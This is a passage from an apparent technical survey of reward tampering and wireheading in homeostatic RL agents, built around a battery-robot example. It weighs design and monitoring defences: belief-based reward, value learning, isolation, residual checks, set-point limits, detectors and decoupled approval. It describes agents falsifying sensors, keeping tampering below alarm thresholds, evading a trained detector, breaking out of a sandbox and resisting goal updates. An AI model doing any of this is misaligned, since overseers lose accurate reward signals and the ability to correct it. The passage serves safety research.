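Planning with today's target doesn't stop an agent from falsifying its sensors, so the designer needs a separate safeguard for them. Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, an approach that Everitt and colleagues call belief-based reward. The agent still needs its sensors to keep its beliefs accurate, but the reward function no longer uses their readings directly.

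Suppose the robot reads a charge of 0.3, freezes the gauge at 0.8, and remembers doing so. It also knows that its motors use 0.003 of the charge per step. It can then estimate the charge without the gauge.

| Steps after freezing | True charge | Gauge | Believed charge | Drive from the gauge | Drive from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.42 |
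| 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Under belief-based reward, freezing the gauge earns the robot nothing and makes it harder to know when to charge, so the robot has a reason to keep the gauge working.

The table assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. If it thinks its motors use only 0.002 per step, it will believe that a tenth of the charge is left when the battery is empty. A working gauge would correct this error.

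Belief-based reward can still encourage tampering if the robot doesn't know that the gauge is frozen. Robots commonly estimate a quantity by predicting it, then moving the prediction part of the way toward the latest reading. If the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way at each step, the frozen gauge raises the estimated charge from 0.3 to about 0.72 within 20 steps, while the true charge falls to 0.24. The drive falls from 0.25 to less than 0.01, so the robot is rewarded for tampering. Belief-based reward removes this incentive only if the robot's model covers the gauge as well as the battery, so that the robot stops relying on a reading it has falsified.

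Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in simpler and more serious ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This reply is less convincing when the model is wrong only about a gauge, because a robot with that error could work normally for a long time before its battery went flat.

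The reward function also has to interpret the model's beliefs correctly. Suppose an update makes the model store the charge used instead of the charge left. A battery with 0.3 left is now stored as 0.7, which the old reward function treats as 0.7 left. The robot would get the most reward by draining its battery to 0.2, which it stores as 0.8. To prevent this, someone has to update the reward function along with the model. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that foresees such updates may try to prevent them, just as it might guard its set-point. An agent that ignores future updates has no reason to prevent them.

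Belief-based reward does not prevent artificial satiation when the need is only a number in memory. After an agent in Metoyer's experiment presses the reset button, its needs really are zero, so an agent with accurate beliefs will believe they are zero. To prevent this, the designer has to reward beliefs about whatever the need stands for, such as whether the agent has picked up the key.

Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward function that takes the agent's entire history of actions and observations as input. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the function can reward only that sequence and so never reward tampering. They think this is impractical, since a designer who knew the sequence could program it directly. A less extreme version for the battery robot would ignore the gauge after any action that altered it, provided that the designer could list all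 such actions.

### Learning which target the designer intended

The previous designs start from a set-point that someone has chosen. A third approach treats the intended target as unknown and has the agent learn it from evidence, but the agent may then manufacture that evidence.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses the reward signal to learn about the true goal. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to an intended target charge of 0.8, 20% to 0.6 and 10% to 0.3. A receiver reports 1 if the robot's charge matches the intended target and 0 if it doesn't, but the robot can rig the receiver to always report 1.

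| What the robot does | Expected chance of seeing 1 | Chance that the charge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Charges to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stays at 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stays at 0.3 and rigs the receiver | 1 | 0.1 |

If the robot sees a 1 while its charge is 0.3 and trusts it, it concludes that the intended target is 0.3. It has shifted its set-point by changing its own evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, their agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so it chooses the action in the last row.

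Their solution is to allow only actions for which the two columns agree. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability that $r$ is the state's true value, given what the agent believes about its goal. For every state the action might lead to and every possible reward, the agent must have

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

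This rules out the last row, and charging is the better of the remaining two. The condition means the agent can't expect an action to push its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief that there is milk, though seeing it should. Putting a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look is like rigging the receiver.

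They prove that, under the constraint, the value of an action $a$ becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

Here $u$ is a possible goal, $C(u)$ is its probability and $u(s)$ is how good state $s$ would be under that goal. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The designer doesn't need to list the forms of tampering in advance, because the constraint compares only the agent's own beliefs.

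Everitt and Hutter also ran a small test with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that showed the highest possible reward of 3. Under most settings, the actions permitted to the constrained agent led only to states with an accurate reward signal.

The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, whereas a battery robot acts thousands of times. The two sets of beliefs must also agree whenever the signal is accurate. Everitt and Hutter ensured this in the test by calibrating the beliefs on two states known to be undistorted. A technician could do something similar while watching the receiver, but it is an open question how well the method works when the beliefs agree only approximately.

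#### Learning from what people do

An agent can also infer its goal from a person's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an agent share a goal that only the person knows at first. Some researchers argued that this avoids wireheading, since the agent treats its observations as evidence about the goal and doesn't try to maximise them.

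Tom Everitt's *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017) gives a counterexample with two states. The person prefers the first, where the agent observes everything correctly. In the second, the person tries to return to the first, but the agent mistakes this for the opposite action. The agent concludes that the person prefers the second state and chooses to stay there. The person can't move from the first state to the second, so nothing they do in the first corrects the mistake.

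For the battery robot, the second state might be a basement where interference garbles radio commands. Whenever the technician tells it to charge, the robot receives an order to stay. It infers that the technician wants it to stay, and remains there until its battery is flat.

A commenter objected that the example works only if the agent can make a move that the person can't. Everitt replied that the agent could also enter the second state by chance. The example depends instead on the person's actions in the first state giving no evidence about the second. Requiring several sources of evidence might help, but a group of distorted states could all support the same false conclusion.

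The example shows that learning from people can leave an agent stuck with a false belief, but not that the agent would seek out the basement in order to be deceived. Everitt and colleagues later concluded that, under assumptions like those for the first design, an agent that learns its goal directly has reason to influence its evidence only to make it more informative. Even that can be harmful, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates its user. The agent's conclusions also depend on the designer's account of how evidence relates to the goal. The usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, doesn't describe signals that the agent has corrupted.

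Another version has the agent pursue the goal it would have been given if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The robot might estimate what target the technician would have set if the robot had driven over and waited. Dodging the technician doesn't change that target, so the robot gains nothing by it. But the robot may ignore a real correction that the technician would not have made in the imagined case, such as a lower target after the robot has overheated its battery on a steep route.

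### What a planner learns to want

The first design assumes that the agent can apply its actual reward function to imagined states. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes an agent that can't do this. It discovers rewards only by receiving them, so it learns to predict them and plans with the predictions. Whenever a reward differs from the prediction, a separate process adjusts how desirable the agent finds whatever it was thinking about at the time.

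Byrnes argues that such an agent pursues the things it has learned to associate with reward, and may or may not pursue reward itself. It might have a weak drive to wirehead, meaning it prefers more reward if all else is equal, or a strong one, meaning it cares about nothing else. Byrnes thinks nearly all humans have at most the weak kind, and expects the same of agents that learn in this way.

The robot's desires depend on the order in which it discovers things, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". If the robot first learns that docking brings relief, docking soon predicts the reward accurately. When the robot later works out that the reward depends on the gauge, it isn't surprised, so its desires don't change. Similarly, a person who likes sweets doesn't start craving particular brain signals after learning that they accompany the taste. But if the robot freezes the gauge by accident and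 receives an unexpected 0.25, the surprise could make freezing the gauge desirable. On this account, a designer should have the robot master charging before it can reach the gauge.

Timing may also help the designer, because agents tend to credit an unexpected reward to the events just before it, and the reward signal comes slightly too late to be credited. But learning may also favour simple sensory signals over abstract ideas, which works against the designer because "the gauge reads 0.8" is simpler than "the battery holds enough energy".

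Byrnes's account of hunger suggests a way to design a robot's needs. One part of the brain learns to predict what a plan will bring, such as a large meal. An older part, which gets information directly from the body, makes that prediction attractive when the animal is hungry and unattractive when it is full. A robot could learn to predict how much charge each plan delivers, and a fixed rule could weight that prediction by the current battery level. A plan to freeze the gauge would score zero because it delivers no charge. This works only if the robot learns its predictions from the charge actually delivered. If it learns them from the gauge, it will learn that freezing the gauge delivers a charge of 0.5.

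Byrnes doesn't think this kind of agent is safe by default, and expects it to sabotage the process that edits its desires once it can. One remedy Byrnes suggests is to find the agent's concept of its own reward signal and fix that concept's desirability at neutral. The account is based on reasoning and parallels with the brain, not on experiments with machines.

### From an ideal planner to a trained learner

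The formal results above apply to an ideal planner, but a trained agent may choose badly, hold false beliefs or never find the best policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the 2016 proof of safe self-modification fails for agents that are not perfectly rational. In their models, an agent that sometimes fails to choose the best action can become exponentially more misaligned over time once it can modify itself. If its only flaw is an inaccurate model, incorrect discounting or slightly wrong goals, the misalignment doesn't grow over time. A robot that changes its set-point by mistake will plan with the wrong target from then on and may make further changes.

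Metoyer's agents failed a task that the best policy would have finished. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that a free reset also ruined learning when a search algorithm had chosen the needs. Removing the incentive to tamper from the best policy therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn not to tamper.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to build such a design into a learner. The method treats each surprising experience as a possible change to the agent's values. Before learning from the experience, the agent simulates two short training runs, one with it and one without. The agent then scores the two resulting policies using its current reward estimates, and discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower.

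Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. One grid world was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that made each rock worth 10, and one control task gave a bonus when a simulated walking robot's motion sensor malfunctioned. Ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. The modified learners never saw the true reward but performed about as well as agents trained on it. On the control tasks, they took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long to train.

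These results are encouraging, but the method first needs examples of honest behaviour. In one grid world, every run avoided the exploit after 300 training steps in a version that lacked it. Without that training, the method did no better than the ordinary learner. The designer of a battery robot would have to let it practise charging while it had no way to alter its gauge or set-point.

How far ahead the agent looks also matters. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies after a single learning update, the check was unreliable because the agent's estimates already favoured the exploit by the time the policy changed. Present-goal planning protects a learner only while its goal is still the intended one.

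The test closest to sensor falsification was Tomato Watering, the world with the deceptive bucket. The method worked there only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked which plants were actually wet. Belief-based reward also requires such a model, and a robot with a frozen gauge would need one that tracked its actual charge.

None of these tasks had a moving set-point, and the method could interfere with intended changes to one. Suppose a technician lowers the battery's target from 0.8 to 0.6. The rewards that follow will surprise the robot, and its old estimates will give a low score to a policy that stops charging at 0.6. The robot might therefore discard the experiences that would teach it the new target, rejecting a legitimate correction for the same reason it rejects tampering.

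## Protecting, checking and pricing access to the channel

A designer can also leave the agent's objective unchanged and protect the interoceptive channel. The designer can block the agent's access to gauges and set-points, compare readings with other evidence, limit how far a set-point can move, or penalize the agent for tampering. Most of these methods come from ordinary engineering, where they usually guard against broken sensors or human intruders. Protecting the channel from a homeostatic agent is harder because the agent can earn reward by getting past the protection. Metoyer's penalty for using the reset button is the only one of these methods known to have been tested directly on such an agent.

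### Keeping the agent out

The simplest protection lets the agent read its set-points and sensor code but not change them. The battery robot's policy could have no write access to the memory that holds these and any stored energy level. If no action can change that memory, the robot can't lower its target of 0.8, edit the program that turns the gauge's voltage into a reading, or reset the stored energy level. This blocks the direct form of all three kinds of tampering.

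It is hard to be sure that no action can affect the memory. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets players run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Players can do this with the ordinary controls, even though they have no permission to rewrite the game.

Separate hardware makes such accidents less likely. A small second computer could hold the set-point, read the gauge and calculate the reward, then send the results to the main computer over a one-way link. This requires extra parts. If the second computer has its own gauge, it also removes a reason not to tamper, because the robot no longer loses useful information by falsifying that gauge.

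The designer can also have the sensor sign its data. A chip in the gauge combines each reading with a secret key to produce a short code, and the reward function accepts the reading only if the code matches. A robot that changes 0.3 to 0.8 between the gauge and the reward function can't produce the right code without the key. Each message also needs a serial number, or the robot could save one from when the battery was full and resend it later. Signing protects only the path from the sensor to the reward function. If the robot connects the gauge to a fully charged spare battery, the gauge will produce a false reading with a valid signature.

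Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Isolation may be enough for a walking controller that outputs only motor commands, since it has few ways to attack a second computer. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning agents lacked the capability for serious tampering. That is no longer a safe assumption for language models, since Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox in simulated security tests. An agent that can write and run code therefore needs other protections as well as isolation. Africa and Ting conclude from their self-grading experiment that robust alignment will probably require verifying that models can't influence the channels through which people evaluate them.

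Metoyer's comparison group, whose reset button did nothing, is the closest thing to a test of isolation on a homeostatic agent. These agents succeeded much more often than those with a working button, which shows the value of a perfect barrier, but they had no way to attack one.

Isolation also prevents useful changes. A robot that can't write to its own settings can't recalibrate a gauge that has drifted or lower its target as the battery ages, so a person has to do both.

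### Comparing a reading with other evidence

Cross-checking, which engineers use to find faulty sensors, can catch a false reading that gets past these barriers. If two gauges on one battery disagree, something is wrong. A third gauge helps identify the faulty one, because the two that agree are probably right.

A model of the battery can take the place of a second gauge. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) describes the basic calculation, which subtracts the value that a physical model predicts, $\hat{y}$, from the sensor's reading, $y$:

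$$r = y - \hat{y}$$

The result, $r$, is called the residual and should be zero when everything works. The method requires analytical redundancy, which means the sensors must provide enough information to calculate the same quantity in more than one way.

Suppose a robot's battery starts with 100 watt-hours (Wh), and the log records a draw of 20 watts for two hours. That uses 40 Wh, so 60 Wh should remain. If the gauge reads 100 Wh, the residual is 40 Wh and the check raises an alarm. The table applies the same arithmetic to other kinds of tampering.

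| What the robot did | Energy in the battery (Wh) | Gauge or stored level | Prediction from the power log | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Froze the gauge at full | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Reset a stored energy level to full | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Moved the set-point to 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Froze the gauge and erased the power log | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The check catches artificial satiation as well as a false gauge, provided that the robot has another way to measure what the stored level represents. It can't catch a moved set-point, because the reading is still correct and no physical quantity determines what the target should be. A designer could compare the set-point with a protected copy, but someone would have to update the copy after every legitimate change.

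The last row shows a more serious weakness. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation via Networked Estimation* (2020) derives its test for the case where one sensor is faulty and the others are sound. This is reasonable for wear and accidents, which rarely leave two faulty sensors in agreement. But a robot that alters both the gauge and the log can make them agree on purpose. There therefore has to be at least one source of evidence that the robot can't alter, such as a meter inside the charger that records the energy delivered.

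Even without tampering, residuals are rarely zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The same paper sets the alarm threshold from the expected size of these errors. Suppose the gauge's and the prediction's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 2 Wh and 3 Wh. The residual then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 Wh. An alarm set at three times that value, 10.8 Wh, will detect a gauge frozen at full after about 32 minutes at a 20-watt draw. With one check per minute and normally distributed errors, it will also sound falsely about four times a day.

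A robot can still gain reward by keeping its tampering below the alarm threshold. If the battery holds 30 Wh and the set-point is 80 Wh, falsely raising the reading by 10 Wh reduces the drive from 0.25 to 0.16 on the earlier scale of 0 to 1. The robot collects 0.09 of the 0.25 reward with little risk of an alarm. A lower threshold would reduce this gain but cause more false alarms.

An alarm also doesn't show which reading is wrong. According to *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020), engineers can detect a fault in a single cell's current or voltage sensor if it has one of each, but they can't tell which sensor is faulty. One remedy, described in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025), is to calculate several residuals, each sensitive to only one fault. Without a way to identify the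 false reading, the robot's software might reject the accurate one.

The gut gives animals a similar but slower check on food. The methods above for machines address faults in equipment such as battery packs and chemical reactors. No known experiment has tested them on a homeostatic agent, which would earn reward by defeating them.

### Limiting how far a set-point can move

Residual tests don't protect the set-point, so it needs its own limits. Candia-Rivera advises keeping an agent's changes to its own goals or strategies within "predefined operational boundaries", with fail-safe policies as a backup. Candia-Rivera also recommends bounded drives, systematic audits, and a separation between the variables that monitor the agent and the policy that acts. No experiment has tested this advice.

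Restricting the target to a fixed range limits how much the agent can gain by changing it. Suppose the battery robot can only set its target between 0.6 and 0.9. With a charge of 0.3, it earns 0.16 by lowering the target from 0.8 to 0.6. Without the limit, it could earn 0.25 by lowering the target to 0.3. The robot still has a reason to charge, because it is 0.3 short of the new target.

A speed limit only delays the change. At 0.01 per day, the target would take 50 days to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. That gives a technician time to notice, but if nobody is watching, the target still reaches 0.3.

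Both limits also restrict legitimate adaptation. A robot that should raise its target from 0.8 to 0.95 before a night shift couldn't, because 0.95 is outside the range. Even with a wider range, the change would take 15 days. The targets of Khan's simulated animals fell quickly under stress, and a limit on the rate of change might have removed the survival benefit. The cocaine model also showed that a range doesn't guarantee safety.

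A more flexible option is to have a technician or a separate program approve each new target the robot proposes. This allows large, fast changes when there is a good reason, but it takes up the approver's time and gives the robot a new point to attack. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, installing a reward function that always gives the maximum. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to sign its updates. The approver also needs evidence that the robot can't alter, or the robot could get an easier target by falsely reporting that its battery is worn.

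These limits address only set-point shifting, not the other two kinds of tampering. The software that enforces them also needs to be isolated so that the robot cannot rewrite the permitted range.

### What a price requires

Where a designer can't block tampering, a price may make it not worth doing. Metoyer's price restored the task once it was high enough. It was easy to apply because the reset was a single, known action. The training code subtracted the price from the task reward every time an agent chose the reset, and only then. The agents could not alter that code.

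If a robot tampers by an unforeseen route, the designer has no such label to look for. One possible detector, which nobody has tested, is a residual test that compares each need with its predicted value. The needs of Metoyer's agent follow a fixed rule, so a program could predict each one from its growth rate and the recorded events. At the slower growth rate, a grasp need of 0.5 should rise to about 0.506 after a step in which the agent picks nothing up. If the need is 0 instead, something has reset it, and the program could penalize the agent.

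The price needed depends on the form of the reward. For the robot 20 steps from its charger, with γ = 0.99, freezing the gauge immediately is worth about 0.05 more than docking under the drive-reduction reward, and about 4.6 more under the imbalance penalty. A one-time price for freezing the gauge must exceed the difference in each case. If the detector catches only one freeze in ten, the price must be ten times as high.

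The higher the penalty, the more an honest robot loses to false alarms. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm on 0.27% of steps, the rate in the earlier battery example, or about 1.7 times in 640 steps. At a penalty of 46 each, an honest robot would lose about 80 per episode before discounting, and it could reduce the loss by ending the episode early.

A penalty for resets also gives the agent a reason to attack the detector. If the robot can switch off the program that records resets, it keeps the full gain and avoids the penalty. The detector and its records therefore have to be out of the agent's reach.

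Even then, the agent may learn to tamper in ways the detector doesn't recognise. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the reward, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing a block. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They then penalised a new agent according to the network's estimated probability that it was tampering, and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%.

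In an earlier test, the detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But the agent that trained against the detector tampered in 84% of episodes, about as often as an ordinary agent with no detector (78%). The agent had learned to turn back and forth between the blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff.

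Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. If the detector isn't used in training, the agent gets no practice at evading it. For the battery robot, a technician could compare the charger's meter with the gauge before approving the robot. The researchers warn that when a detector is used in training, designers may believe tampering has stopped when the agent has only learned to evade detection.

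### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

The main proposal from Uesato and colleagues, decoupled approval, doesn't need a detector. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score how good the other would be, taking its long-term effects into account. Training then adjusts the probability of the scored action according to its score. For a homeostatic agent, this would replace the reward from the gauge with a supervisor's judgement, so it goes further than the other protections.

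Suppose a robot is equally likely to dock or to rig its scores. The supervisor gives docking a score of 1 and rigging a score of 0, but rigging adds 10 to whichever score arrives next. The table shows the robot's calculated average score for each action.

| Action | Robot asks about the action it takes | Robot asks about a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 6 |
| Rig the scores | 10 | 5 |

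If the robot asks about the action it takes, it learns to rig. With separate draws, the extra 10 is equally likely to affect either question, so docking still leads by 1.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every score. Let $\delta$ be the supervisor's true score for action $k$, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi(k)$ the probability that the policy chooses $k$. The average training update is

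$$E[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = E[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make $k$ more likely. Its average over all actions is zero, so the last part disappears and tampering has no effect on the average update. This separation is possible only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

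The proof doesn't cover tampering that raises the score of one particular action. If rigging adds 10 only to questions about rigging, then rigging averages 5 in the example and docking averages only 1. But if the robot rigs on fewer than one step in ten, rigging averages less than 1 and docking still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can work here if the tampering stays rare, but they haven't proved it.

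They tested the method in the world with the apples and blocks. These are the results for the PPO-based version and two agents that learned from ordinary rewards.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, not shown by the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

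The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to the same level. Most of the reduction came from approval itself, not decoupling, because agents trained with approval considered only the immediate score and had no reason to seek a later chance to tamper. The researchers ran each method only twice, and the approval came from a network trained on the true reward. Human supervisors would have to judge the likely effects of actions the agent never carried out.

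Decoupled approval would protect a homeostatic agent against some kinds of tampering better than others. The agent would gain nothing by shifting its set point if the supervisor scored actions against a separate copy of the target. But if the supervisor relies on a robot's battery gauge and the robot has frozen it at 0.8, docking looks pointless and its score falls. Freezing the gauge doesn't earn the robot a higher score, but the robot may still learn not to charge. The supervisor therefore needs an independent measurement of the battery, as a residual test does. A stored need that the agent can reset raises the same problem. This assessment is an inference from how the method works, since Uesato and colleagues' agents had no needs.

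#### Later tests of approval

More recent experiments have tested far-sighted approval without the separate draws. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to consider only near-term reward, while an overseer added approval for actions that seemed useful for the future. In one test, Camera Dropbox, a camera watches an agent move boxes in a grid world. The agent is meant to score with only one box, but it can block the camera and then score twice. Agents learned to do this under ordinary training but not when trained with approval, because blocking the camera helps only with later rewards, which that training ignored.

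This approach can't prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. Under the drive-reduction reward, freezing the gauge can earn 0.25 in a single step, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would still do it. The approach would help if the robot first had to prepare, for example by driving to a service panel and opening it. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem can return if approval depends on how an action turned out. An overseer that waited to see whether the gauge rose would restore the incentive to falsify it. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

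Overseers rarely have perfect foresight, so *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried using trained classifiers instead of a perfect overseer. In Farquhar and colleagues' released data, ordinary training led to a cheating rate of 91.5%. With perfect approval, the rate was zero and agents behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and according to Heath, it failed because it had not learned the task well enough. An agent at that stage may not have learned to cheat yet, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.
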